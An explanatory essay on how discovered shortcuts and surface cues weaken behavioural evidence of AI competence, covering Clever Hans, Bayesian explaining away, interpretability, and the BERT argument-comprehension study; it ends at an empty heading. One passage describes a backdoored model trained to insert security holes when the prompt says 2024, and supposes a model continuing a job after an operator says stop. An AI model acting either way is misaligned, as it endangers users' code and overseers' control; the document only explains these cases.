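# How Benign Mechanisms Explain Away Behavioural Evidence of Competence in AI Models

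## Behaviour as evidence of competence, and how a mechanism can weaken it

People mostly judge what an AI model can do by watching what it does. If a model answers hard physics questions correctly, they conclude that it has some command of physics. Sometimes researchers later find a simpler cause for the behaviour, such as question wording that gave the answers away or training data that already contained them. The correct answers are then weaker evidence of ability. This is called *explaining away*, the drop in probability of one possible cause of an effect once people learn of another cause. The probability may fall only part of the way or all the way back to where it stood before anyone saw the behaviour.

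The textbook case is a horse.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a former mathematics teacher named von Osten was inviting visitors to his Berlin courtyard to see his horse, Hans, who could apparently add, multiply, read, work out dates and pick the wrong note out of a chord. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. Von Osten had spent about four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots, and seems to have believed in the results completely. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. That September a group of thirteen people, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched closely and found no sign of a trick.

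Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments that settled the matter. As Pfungst (1911) describes in *Clever Hans*, he gave the horse the same kind of problem under two conditions. In one the questioner knew the answer, and in the other nobody present did. With numerals on cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests when no one did. For sums, two people each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total, and he got 3 of 31 right. He got 29 of 31 right when the questioners knew both numbers.

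So the answers were coming from the people. Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst eventually spotted the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward a little to watch the hoof, then raised his head with a tiny jerk when the expected tap came. Hans started tapping when he saw the bend and stopped when he saw the jerk. The questioners had no idea they were making these movements, and even spectators who knew what to look for missed them. Pfungst made the same movements himself and noticed them only after seeing von Osten's.

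Pfungst got the decisive evidence by making the movements on purpose. Hans started tapping whenever Pfungst stooped, whether or not he had asked a question, and even a slight lowering of the head was enough in 29 of 30 tries. When Pfungst asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

Pfungst also had a theory of how this came about, and it applies to any system that learns from rewards. When Hans stopped tapping at the right number, von Osten gave him a carrot. The pins, balls and spoken words changed from one exercise to the next, but von Osten always straightened up at the last tap. Hans learned to respond to that movement, although nobody had deliberately trained him to.

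The head jerk is a *surface cue*, a feature of the input that predicts the right answer but is irrelevant to the task. Hans's reaction to it is a *benign mechanism*, a cause of the behaviour that does not involve the ability (or, in other cases, the motive) that the behaviour seemed to show.

### Performance and competence

Hans showed performance without competence. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, and Millière and Rathkopf (2026) adapt it to AI models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. *Performance* is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. *Competence* is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. They chose this wording partly to avoid defining competence as "knowledge", since a critic could object that only people have knowledge. "Fair" also rules out luck,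 as when the right answers on a test happen to be words that come up often anyway. A competence is therefore more general than any one success, and would produce success across a range of tasks, including ones nobody has tried yet.

Performance is an imperfect guide to competence. A student may do well in an exam by cheating, or do badly despite being well prepared because they freeze. Language models can also fail for reasons other than a lack of competence. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss the trouble models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". A language model receives text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so the failure has more to do with how it receives the word than with poor arithmetic.

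*Behavioural evidence* is performance taken as a reason to believe that a model has a competence, or a disposition such as a tendency to deceive. It is never conclusive. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call performance "at best defeasible evidence" of competence, meaning that further information can cancel the evidence even if the score was read correctly.

That further information can be quite limited. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but scores at chance on tests set by other teachers. The tutor starts to wonder whether the student cheated or memorised questions that the tutor had reused. The tutor has a suspicious pattern but no mechanism. Pfungst had both, so nobody needed to speculate afterwards about what else might have caused Hans to fail. Failure on new problems alone always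 leaves room for some excuse of the strawberry kind, but there is much less room when the experimenter knows the cause and can switch it on and off.

### Two meanings of "benign"

The word "benign" covers two claims that are easy to confuse. A mechanism may be *shallow*, meaning that it follows a simple rule, involves no deep ability, and fails wherever following the rule doesn't accomplish the task. Or it may be *innocent*, meaning that it involves no worrying motive.

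In Berlin, separate investigations examined these two claims, and the public confused them. The September group asked only whether anyone was using tricks. It found that von Osten was honest, and many people took this to mean that experts had declared the horse able to think. In his introduction to Pfungst's book, Stumpf complained about this misreading. He also pointed out that the answer to the later question, what the mechanism was, did not depend on von Osten's character. If von Osten had secretly trained the horse to watch for head movements, he would have been a fraud, but Hans's ability at arithmetic would have been the same.

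With AI models, the suspected motive is usually the model's own rather than its owner's, but whether a mechanism is innocent is still a separate question from whether the model is competent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. That rule is shallow, but it is hardly innocent. Now suppose a model carries on with a job after an operator tells it to stop, because two of its instructions clash. That cause would be innocent, but it would not be evidence against the model's ability, which may have been considerable.

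### What a discovered cause does to the conclusion

Finding a mechanism weakens an argument from behaviour, but it does not always show that the conclusion was false. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of information that can make someone give up a conclusion. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If someone has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white, a single black swan rebuts that conclusion. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, and then Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's statement is now weak evidence, but Simon has given no reason to think that every swan is white, and Herbert may have been right by accident.

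The discovery of the head jerk, taken alone, is like Simon's remark. It removes the evidence for Hans's arithmetic by showing that he would have tapped the right answer whether or not he could add. It doesn't show that he couldn't add, since a horse that could add might still have learned to watch people because doing so got him carrots.

Showing that the competence is absent takes further evidence, which Pfungst had. In the tests where nobody knew the answer, Hans could still have used any arithmetic he had, but he got no more than about 10% right in any series. When he wore blinders, he strained to see the questioner and tore at the lines if anyone tried to tie him, which suggests he had no other method. Pfungst concluded flatly that Hans could not read, count or calculate. That is a good rebuttal, but it rests on Hans's failures rather than on the head jerk.

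Pfungst was much more careful about animals in general. He concluded only that Hans had not supplied the proof of animal thought that enthusiasts wanted. He allowed that a horse that had spent its life in a stall might not be a fair sample, and he did not rule out traces of conceptual thought in the animals closest to humans. His experiments thus came close to refuting the claim that Hans could add, but they only removed the support for the claim that some animals can think. People arguing about AI models often mistake the weaker kind of result for the stronger. For example, a study finds that a benchmark was leaky, and a reader concludes that models lack the ability the benchmark was meant to test.

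Discovering that an ability works in an unexpected way does not debunk it. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that has learned a general procedure for addition which differs from the one people use. If the procedure gives right answers across the board, the model can add. They call treating the difference itself as a disqualification "mechanistic chauvinism". Similarly, if Hans had used some unusual method of adding and got his sums right when nobody present knew the totals, he would still have been able to add. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, a discovered mechanism makes the ability superfluous only if the two compete as explanations, so that accepting one means giving up the other. The head jerk competes with mental arithmetic in this way, but an addition procedure does not compete with the ability to add.

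### What interpretability adds

In all of his tests, Pfungst changed what Hans could see or hear and recorded what the horse did, without looking inside him. Researchers can test AI models the same way, but the experimenter has to think of the right change. The September group had looked for the kinds of signal its members already knew and found none.

A plain test score is even weaker evidence of competence. Suppose a model has to continue "The key" with "is" or "are". It might match the verb to the subject of the sentence, or just to the nearest noun. Both rules give "is". They differ on "The keys to the cabinet", an example Millière and Buckner use, where the nearest-noun rule wrongly gives "is". If the test has no sentences of that type, a model using either rule gets full marks. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that two models can give the same output for every input and still compute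 their answers in radically different ways, one of which may break as soon as conditions change.

In a neural network, the difference between two rules lies in numbers that researchers can inspect. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes long lists of intermediate values, called *activations*. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how these values produce the output. Researchers can use it to tell two rules apart even on a sentence where both give the same answer, because each rule relies on different information.

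*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), explains the main kinds of evidence with a test from child psychology. Maxi leaves some chocolate in the blue cupboard, and while he is out somebody moves it to the green one. The question is where Maxi will look, and the right answer is "blue", because he believes the chocolate is still there. But a model could answer "blue" by tracking Maxi's belief, by having memorised the story, or by using some rule of thumb about how such stories go.

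A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations. Here they would collect many such stories, record the activations for each, and train the probe to predict where the character believes the object is, rather than where it really is. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations carry that information. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the task itself instead of reading off a solution that is already there, and that the model may not use the information.

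An *intervention* addresses that second worry. Researchers deliberately change the input or the activations and see what happens to the output. They can delete a piece of information, copy in activations from another run, or push the activations in a chosen direction. If changing the encoded belief from blue to green makes the model answer that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, then the encoded belief is very likely part of what causes the answer. Millière and Buckner cite a real result in which a model's verb agreement got worse after researchers erased the information about singular and plural from its activations.

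Interventions can mislead too. Von Osten believed that his horse Hans could hear a question even when the questioner only thought it. To prove this, he blocked the supposed sound in 20 tests, for instance with padded ear-muffs, and 95% of the answers were wrong. In 28 tests where he did not block it, every answer was right. The difference looks like strong causal evidence, but when Pfungst repeated the tests, he got correct answers with the horse's ears covered, and also without thinking the question at all. Von Osten's expectations had apparently changed his own movements, which were the real cue, whenever he covered the ears.

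A *circuit*, the most ambitious kind of finding, is a part of the network that produces a given behaviour, together with an account of what that part computes. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes circuits as pieces of a model that carry out a recognisable algorithm, such as copying, and notes that most of the successful explanations so far come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Researchers have found circuits for subject–verb agreement, for example. But for the Maxi type of problem, Van Duijn and colleagues rate the evidence as sparse at both the probe and the intervention level, partly because the work requires access to a model's weights, which the companies behind the leading models mostly don't release.

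Even a well-tested circuit may explain only part of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can find one pathway that contributes to it and miss others. Pfungst could show that Hans had no other way to get the answer once the questioner was out of sight. It is much harder to show that a large language model has no other mechanism that produces the behaviour.

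## The probability calculation behind explaining away

Once Pfungst had found the head jerk, Hans's correct answers lost most of their value as evidence. Probability theory has a standard account of this loss, which applies when either of two possible causes could have produced an effect on its own. The computer scientist Judea Pearl described the pattern under the name "explaining away".

Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, gave volunteers an everyday case. Harry is in the house of a new acquaintance and starts sneezing. He may be getting a cold, or he may be allergic to a cat. Then he notices small paw-prints on the furniture, and a cold becomes less likely, because a cat would account for the sneezing. Next he hears a small dog barking in another room. The dog accounts for the paw-prints, so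 the cat becomes less likely and the cold more likely again. Most volunteers got the direction of each change right without doing any arithmetic.

A test of an AI model can have the same structure. Let C be the claim that the model has the competence, S the claim that it has picked up a shortcut (a shallow mechanism) that works on this test, and E the claim that it passes. C and S each make E more likely. Suppose they are independent before the result is known, so that learning about the shortcut would not by itself change the probability of C. The pass connects them, because something must have produced it, and the more likely the shortcut is, the less the competence is needed to explain it.

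### The noisy-OR model

The calculation requires the probability of a pass in four situations: the model has both the competence and the shortcut, only the competence, only the shortcut, or neither. The *noisy-OR* model derives all four probabilities from three numbers. Two are the *strengths* of the causes, where a cause's strength is the probability that it produces a pass when no other cause is acting. The third is the *leak*, the probability of a pass when neither cause is present, for instance through lucky guessing or something nobody has thought of.

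The name comes from the logical "or". Either cause is enough, but neither is fully reliable. The model assumes that the causes work independently, so having the shortcut does not make the competence any more or less likely to succeed on a given occasion. A model then fails the test only if everything that could have produced a pass fails to do so:

P(not-E | C, S) = (1 − leak) × (1 − strength of C) × (1 − strength of S)

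For a model without the shortcut, the last factor drops out, and similarly for the competence.

### A worked example

In this example, C and S each have a prior probability of 0.3 and a strength of 0.9, and the leak is 0.05. These invented numbers are easy to follow if one imagines 1,000 models.

| The model has | Chance of passing | Models out of 1,000 | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9905 | 90 | 89 |
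| The competence only | 0.905 | 210 | 190 |
| The shortcut only | 0.905 | 210 | 190 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 490 | 25 |

About 494 models pass, and 279 of those have the competence. So P(C|E), the probability of the competence given a pass, is about 0.57, up from 0.3.

If researchers confirm that the model has the shortcut, only the first and third rows are still relevant. They contain 279 passing models, 89 of which have the competence, so P(C|E,S) is about 0.32. If researchers rule the shortcut out instead, the probability of competence rises to 0.89.

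A less reliable shortcut weakens the evidence for competence less. With a shortcut strength of 0.5 and everything else as before, a pass raises the probability of the competence to 0.67, and confirming the shortcut lowers it to 0.44. The pass is stronger evidence to begin with, because fewer models can pass using the shortcut alone, and more of that evidence remains once the shortcut is confirmed.

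Explaining away is *complete* if P(C|E,S) equals P(C), so that the probability of the competence returns to its value before the test. It is *partial* if P(C|E,S) lies between P(C) and P(C|E). Explaining away is partial in both runs, but nearly complete in the first, where the shortcut cancels about 93% of the increase that the pass had produced. In the second, it cancels about 63%.

The *Bayes factor* also shows this. It is how many times more likely the result is if the model has the competence than if it lacks it, so a factor of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. In the first run, the pass has a Bayes factor of about 3.0 before anyone knows about the shortcut and 1.09 afterwards. In the second run, the factor drops from 4.8 to 1.8.

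In the noisy-OR model, explaining away is complete only if the shortcut never fails. An AI model with the shortcut would then pass whether or not it had the competence. Glass (2016), in *Explaining Away and the Cognitive Science of Religion*, calls this condition "insensitivity". He was asking whether a scientific account of why people believe in gods would undermine the belief, but the algebra is the same. With a shortcut strength of 1, the probability of the competence falls from 0.54 after the pass to its prior of 0.3 once the shortcut is confirmed.

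This calculation assumes that the researchers are sure about the shortcut. If they are only 90% sure, the probability of the competence in the first run is 0.38 rather than 0.32. As in the barking dog example, if a later study casts doubt on the shortcut, the probability of the competence goes back up.

### When the effect occurs and when it reverses

Explaining away is not a general law about pairs of causes. Henrion and Druzdzel proved that, for causes that are independent beforehand, it occurs exactly when

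P(E|C,S) × P(E|not-C,not-S) < P(E|C,not-S) × P(E|not-C,S)

The left side of the inequality contains the chances of a pass with both causes and with neither. The right side contains the chances with one cause at a time. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, use the term *product synergy* for the property that determines whether explaining away occurs. The synergy is negative when the inequality holds.

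Dividing both sides of the condition by the two chances that involve not-C makes it an easier comparison between two Bayes factors. The left side becomes the Bayes factor of a pass for a model that has the shortcut, and the right side the Bayes factor of a pass for a model that doesn't. In the first run these are 1.09 and 18.1. A pass is strong evidence of competence in a model without the shortcut but almost no evidence in a model with it, so finding the shortcut must lower the probability that a model that passed is competent.

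In a noisy-OR model, the right side exceeds the left by (1 − leak) × strength of C × strength of S, or about 0.77 in the first run. The two sides are equal only if one of the causes does nothing or the effect would have happened anyway.

Other ways of combining causes can reverse the effect. Henrion and Druzdzel's example is a fire, which needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. Someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material should become more confident that there was a source of ignition. The same can happen in a test of whether a model reads Latin, if a quiz question may come with a hint in Latin. Suppose a model that reads Latin and has the hint answers correctly 90% of the time, and otherwise a model answers correctly 10% of the time. If the hint and the competence each have a prior of 0.3, a correct answer raises the probability that the model reads Latin to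 0.59. Discovering that there was a hint raises it further, to 0.79, so a critic would be wrong to claim that the hint debunks the result.

*Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity* (Schupbach and Glass, 2017) gives a case in which two hypotheses shift gradually from supporting each other to competing. The hypotheses are independent, and each has a prior of 0.1. The evidence has a probability of 0.8 if both are true and 0.08 if neither is. Confirming one hypothesis supports the other if the evidence has a probability below about 0.25 when only one of them is true, and counts against it if that probability is higher.

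A third cause that nobody has checked can also reverse explaining away. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013) gives an example in which two causes of the same effect explain each other away whenever it is known whether a third cause is present. But when the third cause has a 50% chance of being present and nobody knows whether it is, confirming either of the first two makes the other more likely. Averaged over the unknown cause, the effect has a probability of 0.99 with both of the first two causes, 0.5 with either alone and 0.3 with neither. The reversal occurs because 0.99 × 0.3 is larger than 0.5 × 0.5. The paper also proves that this never happens in a noisy-OR model, so the assurance that an unchecked cause won't reverse explaining away depends on the causes combining in the noisy-OR way.

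The noisy-OR formula assumes that a model with both the competence and the shortcut gets two chances to pass. An AI model might instead rely on the shortcut whenever it has one, as Hans apparently relied on watching people. Its chance of passing would then be the same with or without the competence, so even a mediocre shortcut would completely explain away the pass. In the second run, with a shortcut strength of 0.5, the probability of the competence would fall to 0.3 instead of 0.44. Which assumption is right depends on how the two processes interact inside the model, which can't be determined from the test score.

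### Why the probability stops at the prior

In both runs, the probability of the competence stays above its prior of 0.3 after researchers find the shortcut. In any noisy-OR model with independent causes, it can't fall below the prior, because having the competence never makes a pass less likely, even in an AI model known to have the shortcut. Finding the shortcut can therefore remove at most the support that the pass had given.

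This is Pollock's undercutting defeater expressed in probabilities. People should end near their starting probability, whether they started at 0.3 or had other reasons to start at 0.8.

Lowering the probability of competence further requires new evidence, and the obvious way to get it is to remove the cue and test again. In the first run, a model with the competence fails the new test with probability 0.095, while a model without it fails with probability 0.95. A failure is therefore ten times as likely without the competence, so it lowers the probability of competence from 0.32 to about 0.045, while a pass would raise it to 0.89.

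The calculation assumes that the two tests are independent given C and S, meaning that the first result would not help someone predict the second if they already knew whether the model had the competence and the shortcut. This assumption may be false. For example, if the model had also memorised the questions, it could pass both tests for a reason that the calculation includes only as part of the leak.

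The original pass makes little difference by this stage. A model that failed the cue-free test without taking the first one would have a 0.041 probability of being competent, compared with 0.045 for the model that passed the first test using a known shortcut.

A possible shortcut weakens a pass as evidence of competence, but it does not weaken a failure as evidence against it. Agosta (2013), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" node distributions, a property of "noisy-or" models*, showed that the causes in a noisy-OR model remain independent if the effect does not occur. In his example, if there are paw-prints in a house, evidence for one cat makes another less likely, but if there are no paw-prints, evidence for one cat has no bearing on another. Likewise, if a model fails the original test, the failure multiplies the odds of competence by one tenth whether or not the model had the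 shortcut.

But the factor of ten comes entirely from the assumption that the competence works 90% of the time. Removing a cue can also make a question longer, stranger or harder to parse, and Millière and Rathkopf warn that such auxiliary factors can make a competent model fail. If the competence works only 50% of the time on the altered questions, a failure lowers the probability of competence to 0.19 instead of 0.045. And if a competent model fails one altered test because of its layout, it will probably fail similar tests for the same reason. Multiplying the odds by one tenth for each failure would then count the same evidence several times.

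### When the shortcut and the competence are related

The calculation assumed, for convenience, that the shortcut and the competence are independent. In real models they may tend to occur together, for example because models that are good at learning pick up both. Or one may make the other less likely, if a model that has found an easy rule gets little further benefit from learning the hard one.

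The next table uses the same strengths and leak as the first run and a prior of 0.3 for the competence. It varies how common the shortcut is among models with and without the competence.

| How common the shortcut is | Probability of competence after a pass | After finding the shortcut, without a test result | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in both groups | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 60% with the competence, 20% without | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
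| 10% with the competence, 40% without | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Never found with the competence | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, finding the shortcut lowers the probability of the competence only from 0.65 to 0.58, but the pass contributes almost nothing to that 0.58. The shortcut is a sign of a good learner in this population, so it alone would put the probability at 0.56. When the causes are related, the right baseline for complete explaining away is therefore P(C|S) rather than P(C).

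The third row can mislead in the opposite way, because the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.10, well below the prior, even though the model failed no test. This drop is legitimate, but it depends on the separate claim that models with this shortcut usually lack the competence, and that claim needs its own evidence.

Glass distinguishes two pathways. On the *indirect* pathway, which he relates to undercutting, one hypothesis accounts for the evidence and so weakens the evidence's support for the other. On the *direct* pathway, which is closer to rebutting, one hypothesis makes the other less likely before the evidence comes in. To combine them, he multiplies the left side of the earlier inequality by P(S|C) × P(not-S|not-C) and the right side by P(S|not-C) × P(not-S|C). A strong enough positive relation between competence and the shortcut reverses the result. For example, if 90% of competent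 models and 20% of other models have the shortcut, finding it raises the probability of competence slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68.

The positive relation is strongest when the competence produces the shortcut. A student who answers exam questions from a page of notes would give the same answers with or without understanding the subject, so Glass's insensitivity condition holds. But if the student wrote the notes, and only someone who understood the subject could have written them, finding the notes is good evidence of understanding. Glass shows that nothing is explained away in a causal chain like this. Insensitivity leads to explaining away only when the causes are independent or nearly so.

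The last row of the table shows the other extreme, where the causes exclude each other. A shortcut and a competence don't have to exclude each other, though people often argue as if they always did. Some of the confusion comes from wording. Only one of them can be the main cause of a particular answer, but a model can have both. Predictions about what the model will do on other tasks depend on whether it has each one.

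Schupbach and Glass discuss the same problem in the debate over what killed the dinosaurs. An asteroid impact and massive volcanic eruptions in India are often presented as rival explanations, although both could have happened and plausibly had little bearing on each other's probability beforehand. They compete only indirectly, if at all, because each is offered as an explanation of the extinction. Some researchers deny that they compete even in this way, and argue that the evidence is much more probable given both events than given the impact alone. Others have suggested that the impact sped up the eruptions, which would be a direct positive link.

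They also ran simulations to measure how much assuming exclusivity reduces accuracy. For each level of direct competition between two hypotheses, they generated ten million random cases and compared the correct calculation with one that wrongly treated the hypotheses as exclusive. The wrong calculation did well at picking the more probable hypothesis as long as there was some direct competition. It did much worse at finding every hypothesis that was more likely true than false. At a competition level of 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1, it found fewer than 75% of them, and when the hypotheses came close to implying each other it found about 35%. It tends to miss cases where both hypotheses are true, which for an AI model means a real competence alongside a shortcut.

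Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, points out that a hypothesis with two causes can compete with a hypothesis that names just one of them, even though the first appears to entail the second. For example, "shortcut and competence" entails "shortcut". Confirming the shortcut therefore doesn't settle whether it is the only cause, which is what people usually want to know.

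### Whether behaviour counts before anyone knows the mechanism

In the calculations so far, passing a test initially counts as some evidence of competence. Some critics of AI evaluation would reject this. They argue that people see minds everywhere, so testers should ignore a system's behaviour until there is a theoretical reason to take it seriously. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, calls this the "overattribution heuristic" and tries to show that it is incoherent when combined with its defenders' other beliefs.

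He finds the heuristic in the work of the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for whom the crucial feature is symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. He also finds it in Gary Marcus's criticism of deep learning, where the feature is a certain kind of structured, symbolic representation. Let F be the claim that a system has the feature. Rushing turns the heuristic into four conditions:

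1. Considered alone, a pass leaves the probability of the competence unchanged.
2. In systems known to have the feature, a pass raises it.
3. In systems known to lack the feature, a failure lowers it.
4. In systems that pass, learning that they have the feature raises it.

From these he derives that P(F|not-E) is greater than P(F|E), which means that a system that fails the test is more likely to have the special feature than one that passes.

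For example, suppose that among systems with the feature, 80% of those that pass and 60% of those that fail have the competence. Among systems without it, the figures are 30% and 10%. A pass is therefore evidence of the competence in both groups. But Condition 1 requires the competence to be equally common among all passing systems and all failing systems, which is possible only if the feature is more common among failing systems than passing ones. If 20% of passing systems and 60% of failing systems have the feature, then 40% of passing systems and 40% of failing systems have the competence.

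Rushing calls this absurd, and it is for the people he criticises, because they think grounding or symbolic structure helps to produce intelligent behaviour and so should be more common among systems that behave intelligently. Under their heuristic, a trash can's failure to answer questions makes it more likely to have symbol grounding. Rushing considers dropping condition 2, 3 or 4 and finds that they couldn't accept any of these options. They therefore have to drop condition 1, and without it behaviour is evidence after all. Conditions 1 and 2 lead to the same result even if the competence is impossible without the feature.

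That argument works against a flat refusal to count behaviour. Rushing also takes on a milder position, that behaviour is very weak evidence unless theory supports it. He writes ε for the small amount by which a pass raises the probability of the competence, and derives

P(C|E) − P(C|not-E) = ε / P(not-E)

The sceptic's position is unattractive whether or not the right side is close to zero. If it is, passing and failing lead to nearly the same opinion of the competence, and Rushing argues that the absurd result then returns in most cases. If it is not, P(not-E) must be tiny, so the sceptic has to expect almost everything to pass.

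But a sceptic can still satisfy all four of Rushing's revised conditions. Suppose the sceptic gives the feature a 1% chance. With the feature, half of all systems have the competence, and without it one in a thousand does. Competent systems pass 90% of the time and others 30%. A pass then raises the probability of the competence from 0.6% to 1.8%, which is tiny in absolute terms. It also raises the probability of the feature from 1% to 2%, so there is no absurdity, and only about 30% of systems pass.

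The pass triples the odds, but the probability rises only slightly because the sceptic started so low. Five passes on tests that are independent given whether the model has the competence would take the sceptic to about 59%. So someone can reasonably be unconvinced by one good test result, but not by an unlimited series of them, unless something else explains them, such as a shortcut that works on all the tests.

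Rushing's proposal allows for such explanations. He would have testers list the mechanisms that might produce a system's behaviour, give each a probability, and judge how strongly the behaviour would support the competence under each. The overall verdict is the average of these levels of support, weighted by the probabilities. He adds that surprising behaviour should also change the probabilities. If a theory predicts that only systems with a certain feature will behave in some way, and a system without that feature keeps behaving that way, the theory becomes less credible.

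### Why the same score can mean less for a language model

Even if passing a test is always some evidence of an ability, it need not be equally strong evidence for every test-taker. Raphaël Millière and Jennifer Hu make this point in work announced for an August seminar (Hughes 2026, *MQ Philosophy WIP*). They measure evidence with the Bayes factor, which separates the strength of a result from anyone's prior opinion of the test-taker. Calculating it requires listing the credible ways to pass without the ability and to fail despite having it. These differ between people and machines, so the same score can be stronger evidence of the ability in one than in the other.

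The worked example can illustrate this. Keep the first run's numbers, but change how likely the shortcut was before anyone looked for it.

| Prior probability of the shortcut | Probability of competence after a pass | After the shortcut is confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The first row might describe a person sitting an exam with no obvious way to cheat, and the last row a model trained on much of the internet. Suspecting a shortcut weakens the evidence even before anyone confirms one. The final figure is the same in every row because once the shortcut is certain, its earlier probability no longer matters. Discovering a shortcut therefore reduces confidence in competence most for those who had thought a shortcut least likely.

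In 2026, *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* used a similar framework to compare how well behavioural evidence and evidence from inside the system can distinguish between computational strategies that could produce the same performance. Behavioural evidence does this fairly well for people, because decades of psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary biology have narrowed down the strategies a person might plausibly be using. Researchers also understand the main things that interfere with human performance, such as inattention, poor motivation and limited working memory, and can allow for them.

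Researchers know much less about which strategies training tends to produce in language models, and the interfering factors are also less familiar. These factors include sensitivity to prompt format, the way a model's input is split into tokens, and the contents of the training data. A good score may therefore fit several strategies about equally well. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* concludes that mechanistic interpretability can distinguish between strategies where behaviour cannot, because it gives more direct access to a model's representations and computations.

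This is plausible for a single score, but well-chosen behavioural tests can tell us more. In the first run, removing the cue moved the probability of the competence from 0.32 to either 0.045 or 0.89, depending on the result, without anyone looking inside the model. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) generalises this idea. Because tasks make different demands, a pattern of passes and failures across them can reveal several abilities that an average score would hide.

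Such tests, like those on Hans, depend on someone thinking of the right cue to remove. A researcher who doesn't know how reliable a shortcut is also can't tell whether to expect a fall to 0.32 or to 0.44. Looking inside a model can help with both problems. It can also show whether a model that has both the shortcut and the competence uses them as separate routes to an answer, as the noisy-OR formula assumes, or lets one override the other.

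## Complete explaining away: when a surface cue accounts for all of a success

In the noisy-OR calculation, a shortcut completely explains away a pass only if the shortcut never fails. Researchers can rarely establish that about a real model, but they can check whether the cue alone is enough to produce the score and whether the score drops when the cue no longer predicts the answer. In 2019, researchers ran such checks on a language model that seemed to understand arguments, several others that seemed to follow sentence structure, and an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses.

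### Arguments and the word "not"

Arguments usually rely on an unstated premise, or *warrant*. For example, "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" relies on the warrant that it is bad to get wet. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model receives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, and has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines do. The designers wrote every wrong warrant to make the reason support the opposite claim.

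The task looked hard because a model needs knowledge such as what redirects have to do with monopoly. In a 2018 competition, only one entry scored above 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on the task's 1,210 training examples. Its best run scored 77%, and its median over 20 runs was 71%. People with no training in the task averaged about 80%. The result surprised Niven and Kao because nobody had given BERT the world knowledge the task seemed to require.

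On the items it found easy, BERT was using cue words in the warrants, especially "not". In 64% of all items, "not" appears in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant is the right one 61% of the time. But "not" can't be the whole explanation. In the test set, the warrant with "not" is right only 52% of the time, so a model that followed "not" and otherwise guessed would score about 52%. BERT also relied on "not" less than simpler models did, and had learned when to ignore it in favour of other cues.

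To measure the combined effect of all the cues in the warrants, Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone. Without a claim or a reason there is no argument to comprehend, yet the best run scored 71%. The best run scored 75% with the reason added and 73% with the claim added. Niven and Kao added these gains of four and two points to the 71% and concluded that cues accounted for the full 77%. That sum is unreliable because it compares only best runs. The median for reasons and warrants together was 57%, well below the 67.5% for warrants alone. Even so, the 71% from warrants alone seriously weakens the 77% as evidence that BERT comprehends arguments.

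Niven and Kao then built a test in which the cues were useless. For each item they made a copy with the claim negated, so that for "Google is a harmful monopoly" the other warrant became correct. Because the item and its copy contain the same two warrants, a model that uses only the warrants will pick the same one both times and be right exactly once. BERT, trained on the original data, scored 53% at best on this test and about 50% on average. They concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

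The warrants-only result weakens the 77% score as evidence of comprehension, because it shows that a model can get most of the way to that score without considering the argument. It leaves open whether BERT understood arguments when it was given them in full. The mirrored test counts against the ability itself, because BERT had the claim and the reason, could have used any comprehension it had, and still failed. In the earlier calculation, this kind of failure without the cue pushed the probability of competence far below its prior.

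Even if the negated claims were harder to read, that would not explain the low score on the mirrored test, because half of its items are the originals. A model that kept its 77% on those and guessed on the negated copies would have scored about 63%.

The task's first paper, *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), had already used mirrored items, but only in the training set. Its models then did no better than guessing, and the experimenters took this as a sign that nobody could solve the task just by looking at the words. Niven and Kao's results suggest instead that the added items had removed the cues from training and left those models with nothing to learn from.

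### The cue-only baseline and the balanced dataset

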